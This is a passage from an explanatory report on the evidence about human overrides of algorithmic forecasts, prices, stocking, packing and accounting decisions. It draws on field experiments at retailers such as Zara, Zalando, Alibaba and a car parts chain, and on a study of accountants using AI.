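Results also vary widely between companies. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites an earlier version of the reanalysis, in which improvements in accuracy ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across datasets and improvements in bias from 37.5% to 77.5%. These are presumably shares of SKUs. If so, adjustments improved forecasts for about five in six products at one company and worsened them for a similar proportion at another. A company therefore can't tell from the average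 whether its own planners help, and has to calculate its own FVA.

Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while reductions usually helped, particularly large ones. A forecasting department could reasonably ask for a better reason for raising a forecast than for lowering it.

Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, which seriously weakens the usual defence of human review. The planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use in predicting demand. This is compatible with the success of large reductions, because a planner can make some of them without knowing anything about the market. If a one-off order inflates the sales history and the software projects it forward, the planner can see from the graph that the forecast is too high and cut it. Better software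 could make the same correction. Fildes and colleagues also found that statistically removing bias from the adjusted forecasts improved them, which suggests that part of the planners' error was predictable.

### Why planners adjust

In a conference talk, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) single out a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism as two motives for adjusting forecasts.

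A planner who reacts to the last error is usually correcting for it a second time, because the software has already done so. Suppose the forecast was 100, sales were 130 by chance, and the smoothing method moves the forecast a fifth of the way towards the latest figure. The new forecast is 106. If the planner raises it to 120 because of last month's miss, and demand returns to 100, the error is 20 instead of 6. But ignoring past errors can be just as bad. In the four-company data, the adjusted forecasts often missed in the same direction twice in a row, so planners had corrected too little. The pattern was strongest at the retailer, as expected, since its staff added a buffer every week.

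Newer software may not stop this habit. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises research based on two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was changing its forecasting system. Managers reacted more strongly to errors in AI forecasts than to errors in a traditional model's forecasts, and made larger adjustments after the AI had performed poorly.

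Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners overestimate the effect of promotions and price cuts, partly because the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing influences them. Planners are more realistic about bad news. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a study by Trapero and others of a manufacturer whose adjustments for promotions could help but were often too large.

Some forecasts are inflated by fear of a shortage rather than by optimism. In a survey that Fahimnia and colleagues also cite, 63.9% of forecasters considered it more costly to forecast too little than too much. A planner who would be blamed for an empty shelf has a reason to forecast high even when expecting ordinary demand. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, a company's target for product availability can also raise forecasts, even when forecasters are told to predict only the most likely demand. If this is the cause, telling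 planners to be less optimistic won't help much, and the company would do better to separate the forecast from the decision on how much stock to hold.

Planners also trust recent history too much. Some planners at the four companies fitted the statistical method to only six months of sales, too little data for it to find a seasonal pattern, and then adjusted the poor forecast that resulted. Their explanations of past sales could be elaborate. One forecaster said that sales had risen because customers stocked up before a price increase, and that they had not done so the year before because interest rates were high.

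Researchers mostly have to infer these motives, because companies rarely keep a usable record of them. In the survey, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Three had software with a field for notes, but when asked about past adjustments, the forecasters could not explain them from their notes.

### Supermarket orders

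In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied a supermarket chain where store managers could change orders proposed by software. Across 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets, the managers consistently moved orders forward from peak days to quieter ones. Forecast accuracy cannot show the value of this kind of override, which changes when goods arrive.

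The software was designed to minimise costs, but it left out the cost of handling goods in the store. Suppose it proposes delivering 40 cases on Tuesday and 160 on Friday, and the staff can unpack 100 a day without overtime. A manager who moves 60 of the Friday cases to Tuesday has to store them for three more days but evens out the work. The software also left out the sales a store can gain by having products on the shelf more reliably, which is another reason to order early. Its calculations therefore included the extra inventory from these changes but none of the benefits.

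Whether the managers moved an order depended on shelf space, the size of a case relative to average sales, the variety of products, the uncertainty of demand and errors in the system's seasonal pattern. It makes sense that space and case size matter, because if a case arrives early and doesn't fit on the shelf, someone has to carry it to the back room and out again. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers improved on the system because their changes closely followed the circumstances of each product.

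The researchers then used the managers' behaviour to improve the software. Their method follows management coefficients theory, an older idea that experienced managers respond to the right things but inconsistently. They estimated from past decisions how managers respond on average to factors such as shelf space and case size, then applied that response every time. In the earlier formula, this keeps the part of the override that depends on circumstances and removes the random part. The resulting orders spread the work more evenly than the managers' own, with about the same number of days of inventory.

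This is a better use of overrides than counting them as disobedience, but it has limits. The rule can only repeat what managers did in the past, so it can't account for a road closure next week. It would also copy managers' bad habits along with their good ones if nobody checked whether they made sense. In this case, the researchers could point to two real costs behind the behaviour. They compared the rule with the managers on workload and inventory, but not on profit.

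### Price recommendations at Zara

At the fashion retailer Zara, by contrast, managers overrode a system for reasons that its designers had tried to move away from. Zara holds clearance sales of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and a manager for each country decides every week which prices to cut. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied how these managers responded to software that recommended prices.

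Before the software, the managers divided the remaining stock of a product category by its current rate of sale to see when it would run out. If that date fell after the end of the sale period, they cut the price. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock. The new system forecast demand at different prices and looked for the combination of prices that would earn the most revenue. That can mean leaving some clothes unsold. If 100 dresses remain and the store could sell 70 at €20 or all of them at €12, the higher price brings in €1,400 and the lower one €1,200.

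In a 2008 pilot in two countries, Zara's price recommendation system increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily. But in the winter sales of 2010, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores accepted only 61.0% of the recommended prices. Those in franchise countries, where another company ran the stores, accepted 46.4%. When managers deviated, they usually chose lower prices. The median recommendation was no price cut, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%.

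Managers still relied on the old measure. For each additional week that a category would take to sell out, managers in countries where Zara ran its own stores were 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the recommended price, and their average deviation from it was about 11% larger. Franchise managers reacted in a similar way. The screen's design encouraged this, since its designers had modelled it on the old weekly report and displayed stock and speed of sale prominently. Unsold stock is also easier to picture than forgone revenue.

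Workload affected Zara's own managers and franchise managers differently. At the start of the 2010 winter sales, there were more than 200 price categories to decide on in the 20 product groups studied. Under Zara's rules, categories given the same price could not be separated again, so managers could reduce future decisions by merging them. With each additional category in a group, Zara's own managers became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely, although the evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that Zara's own managers, who worked side by side at headquarters in Spain, felt they had to prove themselves, while franchise managers were content to let the software handle a complicated week.

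Zara changed the screen twice. From summer 2011 it showed each manager the revenue earned so far as a percentage of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. This had no clear effect on adherence. A manager who saw 43%, for example, could not tell whether that was good. From summer 2012 the screen also showed the manager's own figure for the same product group and week of the previous year. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in Zara's own countries.

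Since Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, this estimate assumes that adherence would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. That assumption may not hold, because the managers in Zara's own countries had helped design the changes, unlike the franchise managers. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that the gain was largest, at 15.3 points, among franchise managers who had previously adhered least, while adherence fell by 4.7 points among those who had adhered most. Some of that pattern would appear even without a new screen, because people with an unusually low or high figure in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next.

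Revenue, measured by the same performance figure, was also higher overall in winter 2013 than in winter 2010. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that managers who deviated more often achieved less revenue. The pilot is stronger evidence for the system than this link, which is only weak evidence that the overrides reduced revenue. When the season's clothes sell badly in a country, more stock is left over, the manager cuts prices more often, and revenue is low whoever sets the prices.

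### Which car parts to stock

Overrides can also determine whether a product is available at all. Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole studied a car parts retailer that sells nearly half a million different parts but whose average store has room for about 25,000. A predictive model recommends which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers can overrule it. The researchers describe their findings for one product category in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, published in FM magazine.

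The managers overrode about 48% of the recommendations. They did the right thing in 53% of all decisions, either by leaving a good recommendation alone or by changing a bad one in the right direction. In about 10% they left a recommendation alone when they could possibly have improved it, and in 38% they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have. By these figures, around four in five overrides were mistakes. If the model was right in all of that 38%, a company that always followed it would have been right about 80% of the time.

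The researchers nevertheless recommend keeping managers involved, because managers' judgment was better than the model's for new parts and parts with volatile demand. The model had little useful past data for these parts, and managers were better at anticipating changes in the chance of a sale. But managers overrode the model only slightly more often in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for one that had been on sale for five years, which is enough to raise the average override rate of 48% to only about 50%. For parts with volatile demand, the odds were 5.7% higher. A company could get more out of its managers by sending them the new and volatile parts and leaving most of the others to the model.

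The managers' judgment was worse when store owners put pressure on them. Some stores belong to the retailer and others to independent owners, who are careful with their cash and tend to see the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores were downward, compared with only 7% for the retailer's own stores. Many of the reductions for independent stores kept out parts that would probably have sold. In the forecasting data, however, reductions were the adjustments that usually helped. The direction of an override is therefore a useful warning sign only while the pressures behind it stay the same. In a company whose customers want to hold less stock, reductions may need closer review than increases.

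The article suggests changing the incentive, for instance by selling on consignment, so that the owner pays for a part only after a customer buys it. The owner then has less reason to pressure the manager.

### What override records leave open

Reviewers choose which cases to override, and these differ from the ones they leave alone, so comparing the two groups' errors doesn't measure whether the overrides helped. In an invented example, a system's average error is 10 units for 100 ordinary products and 50 units for 20 products on promotion. The planner adjusts only the forecasts for promoted products and reduces their average error to 40 units. The adjustments helped, but the adjusted forecasts still have four times the error of the others. The same comparison can also make adjustments look more helpful than they were. After adjustment, the manufacturers' lowered forecasts had a mean error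 of 26.6%, while the forecasts their planners left alone had a mean error of 60.5%. The planners would not necessarily have halved the error on the rest by lowering those too.

Researchers studying forecasts can avoid this comparison by checking the original and adjusted figures for the same product against the same sales, so the evidence on forecasts is better than the evidence on prices and stocking. Zara never learns what it would have earned that week at the price its manager rejected, and a car part that a manager keeps out of a store cannot sell there. For those decisions, researchers have to estimate what would have happened, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well they know why the manager intervened. Acceptances are also hard to interpret. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that a manager who confirms a recommended price may have been persuaded by it or may already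 have had the same price in mind.

Even a correct FVA for every adjusted forecast would measure only the adjustments people chose to make under the existing rules. If a company banned increases, planners might stop passing on news of promotions, or ask the sales department to alter the history the software uses. If it required them to review every forecast, they would spread the same hours over more products, including ones they know less about. A more accurate forecast also doesn't guarantee more profit, since an error on a cheap item with plenty of stock costs little. Kesavan and colleagues observe that the forecasting literature had studied accuracy extensively but lacked causal evidence on profits. To get that evidence, a company has to choose at random where people may override the system.

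## Field experiments that allowed or blocked overrides

Two experiments in car parts retailing randomly allowed or blocked merchants' overrides, with opposite results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that overrides cut profitability by 5.77%. In a later experiment, published in 2025, Kesavan and colleagues found that overrides raised it by 4.92%. Merchants in the first experiment could reverse the software's decision, while those in the second could change the demand forecast that the software used to make its decision.

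### Vetoing the removal of car parts

Car parts are hard to stock because there are many of them and each sells rarely. A single car model has about 30,000 parts, few of which fit any other model, and retailers turn over their inventory only about once a year. Customers who need a part to get back on the road will go elsewhere rather than wait for a delivery. The retailer in the first experiment built a tool that predicted demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, among other data. The tool flagged parts that weren't worth their shelf space, but the company's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept the parts.

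George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes how Kesavan and Kushwaha tested human overrides of automated decisions at a retailer. For 12 months, the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products.

The stores that followed the vetoes were 5.77% less profitable. The vetoes raised profitability by more than 23% for growth-stage parts, which are new to the market, but reduced it for mature and declining parts. The overall effect was negative because mature and declining parts made up the vast majority of the range.

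Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did well with new parts because they talked to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner has it repaired at a dealership, which buys the parts from the manufacturer. The retailer therefore sells few of these parts at first, but the manufacturer already knows which ones are selling and can tell a buyer who asks. The researchers learned in interviews that such conversations happen all the time. The experiment showed that the vetoes helped for new parts, but it did not vary which buyers spoke to suppliers, so it could not establish why.

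### Changing the forecast behind the decision

The second experiment covered 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers and involved 24 merchants. For most parts, a merchant could change the demand forecast before an inventory algorithm decided which stores should start or stop carrying the part. For the others, the algorithm used the original forecast. As in the first experiment, the algorithm mostly removed parts from stores. The average part was added to about five stores and dropped from about 21.

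The gain of 4.92% is an average over all these parts. Kesavan and colleagues recalculated the effect in seven other ways, such as using higher and lower costs of holding stock, leaving out parts with no sales, and leaving out the most extreme 2% of results. Profit was lower without the merchants every time.

Kesavan and colleagues looked for larger gains where merchants had more motivation, opportunity or ability to improve a forecast. Merchants have more motivation when a part has a high margin, more opportunity to improve on the software when the part is new, and presumably more ability when the supplier is large, because they have better sources of information. The results fit all three ideas, but the differences varied greatly in size. Measured in standard deviations of profit, the loss from excluding merchants was 0.46 larger for growth products than for established ones, 0.05 larger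 for parts from large suppliers than for those from small ones, and 0.03 larger for high-margin parts than for low-margin ones.

The result for growth products rests on few parts. Only 521 of the 17,476 parts were growth products, and the published group averages imply that the company automated about one part in seven, which would leave roughly 80 growth products without a merchant's input. Still, this is the one point on which the two experiments agree, despite their opposite overall results.

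A part's margin here means its total profit in the year before the experiment (unit sales times profit per unit), so a cheap part that sells in large numbers can count as "high-margin". Kesavan and colleagues ranked all parts by this measure and divided them into ten equal groups. Nearly all of the gain came from the top two groups.

| Parts, by gross margin in the previous year | Share of total gross margin | Share of the net gain from overrides |
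|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Second tenth | 21.0% | 31.1% |
| Third tenth | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Remaining seven tenths | 8.9% | −6.8% |

The top tenth's share of the gain is close to its share of the margin, so much of the concentration is due to a few parts earning most of the money. Overrides made no measurable difference in four of the other seven tenths and reduced profit in three. If the retailer had let merchants change only the forecasts in the top three tenths, it would have gained about 7% more from overrides and saved the merchants more than two thirds of the work. The 7% estimate is somewhat optimistic, because it relies on choosing the best groups after the results are known, and the estimates for single groups are imprecise.

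When the merchants chose which forecasts to override, they did not concentrate on high-margin parts. Among established products, they overrode the forecast for 82% of the high-margin parts and 79% of the low-margin ones. Their average change was 17% for high-margin parts and 13% for low-margin ones.

### When accuracy and profit diverged

For growth products, both accuracy and profit improved. The merchants reduced the mean squared error, scaled by the number of stores, from 5.98 to 2.35.

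The merchants significantly increased profit on the high-margin half of the established products and made no clear difference to profit on the other half. A company that judged them by forecast value added would miss this gain and conclude that their work on these products, 97% of the range, was wasted, because the average error was practically the same with them (2.25) as without them (2.26). The error fell by 0.55 for the high-margin parts and rose by 0.53 for the low-margin ones, although the evidence for the first change is weak and the second could be due to chance. These changes cancel out in the average because it counts every part equally, whereas high-margin parts have more effect on profit.

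Overrides also raised profit more for parts from large suppliers than for parts from small ones, but they improved accuracy about equally little for both. This may be because the algorithm uses forecasts to decide whether each store carries a part. Suppose a store should carry any part that will sell at least two units a year. If a part will sell three and a merchant raises its forecast from 1.9 to 2.1, the error hardly changes, but the store now carries the part and makes three sales. If another part will sell eight and the merchant raises its forecast from 5 to 8, this removes a much larger error, but the store would have carried the part anyway. To find out what overrides are worth, a company therefore has to weight forecast errors by the money at stake and check which decisions changed.

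### Why the two experiments might disagree

Old parts dominated both experiments, so the mix of new and old parts does not explain why overrides had opposite effects on profit. Among the old parts, overrides reduced profit on mature and declining ones in the first experiment and raised it on established high-margin ones in the second.

The most interesting difference is what the merchants could override. Suppose the forecast for a part is 1.8 in the store with the two-a-year rule and 0.5 in another store. A merchant who thinks the software underrates the part raises both forecasts by 15%, to 2.07 and 0.58. The first store then keeps the part and the second drops it, whereas a veto of the removal would keep it in both. Changing the forecast lets the merchant add information while the software still weighs it against the cost of the shelf space. A veto replaces the whole calculation, including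 elements the merchant has no special knowledge of.

People may also accept a decision more readily if it uses their own forecast. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment with a beverage vending machine business. Workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but were more willing when the algorithm used their forecasts. Including workers' forecasts matters most where they can reject the final decision.

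But the two car parts experiments also differed in which parts the merchants reviewed. In the first, the tool flagged underperforming parts, and merchants could override it only to save a part. In the second, the gains came from the parts that had earned the most the year before, and a tool of that kind would flag few of those. Merchants may therefore be good at forecasting important parts and bad at deciding which poor sellers to keep. If so, both results could be right whatever form the override takes.

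The two experiments also made different comparisons, the first between stores and the second between parts. If a merchant keeps a part that displaces a better one, the store's profit falls, and a comparison between stores includes that loss. In a comparison between parts, the displaced part may belong to the automated group, so the loss could make automation look worse. The software and the merchants' skill may also have changed between the experiments. After the first, Kesavan and Kushwaha planned further experiments with the same retailer, so some merchants in the second may already have known how their vetoes had turned out.

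The two experiments differ in at least four ways, so nobody can tell which difference reversed the sign of the result. A single experiment could show which one did if it randomly assigned the same kinds of parts to three groups in the same months: one with no overrides, one in which merchants change the forecast, and one in which they change the decision. Until then, the claim that people should correct a system's inputs and not its outputs is a plausible hypothesis supported by one result. After the first experiment, the researchers suggested a different division of labour, in which buyers choose the products and the algorithm decides which stores get them.

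### Blocking discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has tested whether it can tell good price overrides from bad ones in advance. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments there, and Zalando employs three of the paper's four authors. Each week, a machine-learning model forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 levels of discount. A second algorithm then chooses a discount between 0% and 70%, aiming for the highest profit that still meets a revenue target. Fixed limits prevent it from changing a price too much in one week or discounting too deeply.

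Category managers can override the algorithm's discounts. Each knows one part of the fashion market, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may see a trend that the data do not yet show. They can only lower prices, and their discount for a product applies in every country, while the algorithm sets a different discount for each country. A manager who marks down a winter coat everywhere because it sells badly in Spain also gives up money in Finland, where it might have sold at full price. At the time of the study, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

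Pricing managers in each country then approve or reject the discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discount suits the country's targets, without examining individual prices. If half the products in a batch have a senseless discount of 60% and the other half have none, the average is 30%, and the batch may pass. The second approval therefore controls only how much Zalando discounts in total, much as the Coast Guard's officers confirmed the total of a payment file.

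### Predicting which overrides are poor

Zalando used its existing forecasts to find the bad discounts. For each override, it compared the expected profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price, then ranked all overrides by the difference. Suppose the company expects to earn €12 on a pair of boots at the algorithm's price and to lose €3 at the manager's. For a dress, it expects to earn €8 at the algorithm's price and €7 at the manager's. The boots override ranks lower because it reduces expected profit by €15, compared with €1 for the dress.

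The forecast does not include the manager's private information, so it could be wrong about both products. That information would have to be worth €15 a pair to justify the discount on the boots, but only €1 to justify the one on the dress. The ranking therefore works without the manager's private information, as long as such information is rarely valuable enough to outweigh a very poor predicted result.

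An algorithm that has already searched for the best price can still rate a manager's price above its own. Huelden and colleagues explain that the software must stay within fixed limits, which protect the company against errors in uncertain forecasts. It may therefore calculate that a deeper discount would earn more but be unable to choose it. A manager is allowed to exceed the limits, and when the forecast and an expert independently favour the deeper discount, the company has two reasons to risk it.

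In the first experiment, Zalando took the 50% of overrides with the worst predictions, which affected 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days it blocked these overrides in a randomly chosen half of the product groups. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their behaviour in response. Zalando assigned whole groups of similar products within a country, because a customer who sees one pair of boots at a higher price may buy a similar pair instead. If the two pairs were in different arms of the experiment, the switch would exaggerate the difference between the arms.

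Blocking the overrides raised prices by about a third. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The effect on profit was 58% smaller for the better half of these overrides than for the worse half, so the ranking also distinguished better overrides from worse ones within the poor group.

The second experiment tested all overrides, regardless of their predicted quality. It covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and managers overrode about 7% of the prices. The table shows the effects of blocking overrides and includes only products with an override. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

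| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit | Range for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half | −65% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: better half | −50% | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking every override had no significant average effect on profit, either for these products or for the whole range. Blocking the better half of the overrides, however, cut profit on those products by about a third, so those discounts had earned the company money. Blocking the worse half may have raised profit a little, but the estimate is also compatible with a small loss. Blocking raised prices by about 15% in both halves, so the better overrides were not just smaller discounts.

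### How much weight the 237% can bear

The 237% gain applies only to the selected products, and it is a percentage of a small number. Under the managers' discounts, one half of these products made a profit and the other a loss, so the two partly cancelled out. If the worse-ranked half lost money, as seems likely, the published figures imply an overall loss. A 237% increase would then turn, for example, a loss of €100,000 into a profit of €137,000. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean that Zalando, or even this part of its range, more than tripled its profit.

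The second experiment did not reproduce the effect. Its worse half covers the same part of the ranking as the first experiment's whole sample, yet the estimated gain is 11%. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant result to the smaller sample. A smaller sample can explain why an 11% gain is hard to distinguish from zero, but even the upper end of the range is only 30%. The difference in starting profit could account for some of the gap, since percentage gains become very large when the starting profit is close to zero. The discounts were also deeper in the first experiment, and blocking them raised prices about twice as much as in the second. The predictions clearly separate better overrides from worse ones, but how much a company gains by blocking the worse ones could vary widely from month to month.

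Both experiments were also short, given that clothes go out of fashion. Category managers often lower prices because too much stock is left. When Zalando blocked their discounts and sales fell by 65%, the unsold boots stayed in the warehouse, and the company may have had to sell them for less at the end of the season. A 15-day result does not include any such loss. To measure it, the company would have to follow the same products until it had cleared the stock.

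The experiments offer some evidence of why overrides fail. When Zalando blocked overrides, prices for the same product varied more between countries. That fits the idea that a single discount for all markets is part of the problem. If so, Zalando could try letting managers limit a discount to the countries they have in mind before blocking their decisions. Blocking could also lose its effect once managers learn how it works and adapt their proposals, as could the formulas that correct planners' forecasts.

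### Choosing the trade-off instead of the price

Zalando has since moved some of the human decisions to a different level. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a system for sales campaigns such as Black Friday, which take up about 35% of the year. Before, the company set campaign prices with a mixture of algorithms, manual analysis and rules of thumb, and aimed for a target average discount. The new software instead chooses the discount for each product that maximises

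long-term profit + α × revenue during the campaign

The software sets hundreds of thousands of prices, too many for anyone to check one by one. The company's staff instead make a strategic choice about how much long-term profit to give up for quick sales. They do this by choosing α, the weight on immediate revenue. At α = 0.2, the software gives up as much as 20 cents of long-term profit for another euro of revenue now. It calculates several versions of the whole price list with different values of α and shows the staff the expected profit, revenue and average discount for each. They pick one, and can still intervene by hand in an unforeseen situation such as the pandemic of 2020.

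In 23 randomised tests across 12 markets in 2023 and 2024, Zalando's new pricing system earned about 6% more profit than the old mix of manual and automated pricing, with similar sales and revenue. Zalando changed the software at the same time, so the tests don't isolate the effect of removing manual pricing. The old software forecast demand by the week, which is too coarse for campaigns that last six days on average, and the new software forecasts it by the day. The better forecasts could account for some or all of the gain.

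### Packers who take a larger box

A company can also predict an override and change the proposal, rather than allow or block the override. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, did this in warehouses of the Alibaba Group, the Chinese online retailer. Workers there received instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack in which box and in what order. The algorithm was designed to minimize empty space. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box.

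Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker knows something the algorithm does not and finds a better solution. A worker can see that a soft toy squashes easily or that a lamp needs padding. In a complexity deviation, the instruction may be correct, but the worker can't or doesn't want to carry it out exactly. Six items may fit into a small box in only one arrangement, and a worker who doesn't find it after a few attempts fetches a larger box and starts again. The first attempts waste time, so the company would have been better off if the algorithm had prescribed the larger box at once.

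The researchers trained a machine-learning model on past packages to predict when workers would switch to a larger box. When a switch was likely, a new algorithm changed the instruction in advance. The researchers then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. According to Northwestern University's page on the study, the experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and included 757 workers and 782,360 packages.

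For the packages the model had picked out, workers took a larger box than prescribed 23.8% of the time, down from 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from Washington University's business school, reports that the method could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

The packing time is better evidence than the lower override rate because it measures the work directly. However, even among the selected packages, workers had kept to the old algorithm's box about 70% of the time, so if the new algorithm prescribes a larger box for all of them, most will use more cardboard than they need. The change saves money only if the time saved is worth more than the extra cardboard, so the company should limit it to packages for which workers are likely enough to switch to a larger box.

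The method also accommodates every predictable deviation. That makes sense for packing boxes, because even a fully informed worker may be unable to fit the items in. At Zalando, the software would learn to propose the same unprofitable discounts as the managers.

### Recommended orders in convenience stores

*Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) reports a field study of a convenience store chain in mainland China, comparing stores that received an ordering system with stores that did not. The system checked the stock and filled in a recommended quantity for each item, which the manager could change. The stores with the system improved their service level, a measure of how reliably they had products available, by 2.9% without holding more inventory. Sales and revenue did not fall.

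The managers also spent 36.5% less time on ordering. Chong's *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, an account from Singapore Management University, says the time fell from 72 minutes a day to about 45. The system ran for more than six months in 2019 in about 20 stores, each with around 1,000 items. The company could not afford sophisticated software, so the algorithm was simple. Most managers had previously walked around the store to check the shelves while serving customers. With the system, they could order from home or on the way to work.

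Managers often ordered popular items before the system recommended it. They ordered more drinks in a heatwave, and stores in business districts prepared for companies that bought snacks in bulk for events. The system could not easily predict such demand from the sales history of the whole chain. Li, Wang and Xu regard the managers' discretion as an important complement to the software.

The abstract of a 2022 talk by Xu, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, is much less favourable. It reports that managers delayed orders the system recommended, placed others it did not, and tended to increase the quantities. They followed the algorithm least when it was most precise and most when it was least precise, which is when their own judgment would have been most valuable. The abstract calls this a compliance trap. Managers probably trust themselves when demand is steady and the task looks easy, and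 turn to the software when demand is erratic, although a simple algorithm predicts steady demand best.

Both accounts can be true, since a system can save time and improve service even if managers override it in the wrong cases. The size of the loss from those overrides is unknown because managers could change the orders in every store that had the system. To measure it, the chain would have had to make the recommendations binding in a random selection of stores, as the car parts retailer did with its removals.

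## Evidence from invoice checking and bookkeeping

Evidence on human review is more limited in accounting than in forecasting and pricing. The most detailed field study, Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), mostly compares accountants who chose to use AI with accountants who did not. Researchers have more often tested the AI models alone. Those tests show which errors the software makes but not how many of them reviewers catch, which a company also needs to know.

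### Accountants who use generative AI

Choi, at Stanford, and Xie, at MIT, combined a survey, transaction records and a small experiment. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that they surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. The transaction data came from a company that sells AI-based accounting software, which classifies transactions, summarises contracts and looks for anomalies in the books.

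Nine of the people surveyed worked for the partner firm and almost all the others used its software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, so they concern older tools than the models in the benchmarks below. About 10% of the accountants used AI in their daily work, and another 10% had never tried it. If only daily users counted as AI users, the survey comparisons would be based on about 28 AI users.

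| Result for accountants with AI | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more | Correlation |
| Billable hours | 21% more | Correlation |
| Share of time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points less | Correlation, extensive users |
| Monthly closing of the books | 7.5 days sooner | Correlation |
| Number of ledger accounts in use | 12% more | Correlation |
| Speed and accuracy in classifying transactions | Higher | Randomised pilot |

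The figure for billable hours comes from PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*. The reduction in data entry is about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Accountants took about 21.6 days on average to close a month's books after the month ended, so closing 7.5 days sooner cuts that time by about a third.

The correlations may overstate AI's contribution. In the trial's registration, Choi and Xie note that the accounting firms in the field data had chosen to use AI. A firm with orderly clients and up-to-date bank records might adopt AI early, but would close its books quickly even without it. Accountants with many clients also have more reason to try a tool that saves time. The first version of the registration, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (2024), proposed a randomised controlled trial to address these problems. By April 2025 the project had become an analysis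 of the software company's data with a separate experiment.

The experiment randomly assigns accountants to work with or without AI help on tasks such as classifying transactions and reconciling accounts. The registered plan was for 50 accountants with AI and 50 without. In the pilot, those with AI worked faster and put transactions in the right accounts more often. This is the study's only randomised finding, and it supports giving accountants the software. It does not show that the accountants improved on the software's proposals. To test that, the researchers would need a third group of transactions that the software classified without review.

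### What the quality measure counts

Choi and Xie measure quality in the field data mainly by the granularity of the general ledger, meaning the number of different accounts a firm uses to classify its transactions. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of splitting payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. A manager can learn more from the separate figures than from a single total.

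More accounts help only if the entries in them are correct, though. Suppose a company pays for 100 team lunches. A careful bookkeeper puts them all under "meals", while the software spreads them over "meals", "travel" and "staff welfare". The software's ledger has three times as many accounts for the lunches and is less accurate. Closing the books sooner is ambiguous evidence too, since a firm can save days by automating data entry or by checking less. Checking a random sample of the entries would measure accuracy directly.

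### When the software is unsure

The software gives each suggestion a confidence score. According to Murray, senior accountants stepped in when the score dropped, while junior staff more often accepted output that the software had flagged as uncertain. Junior staff also gained less from using AI. According to the paper, as quoted by CFO Dive, less experienced accountants "may rely on the AI even when its confidence is low", or may make too little use of its suggestions. Junior accountants would make both mistakes if they gave the software about the same weight whatever the score.

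Experienced accountants were also more selective about which tasks they gave to AI. Accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for classifying transactions and 3% less for accruals, which are expenses a company records before it has paid or been billed for them. Estimating an unbilled legal fee, for example, takes knowledge of the case, while classifying a payment to a phone company is routine.

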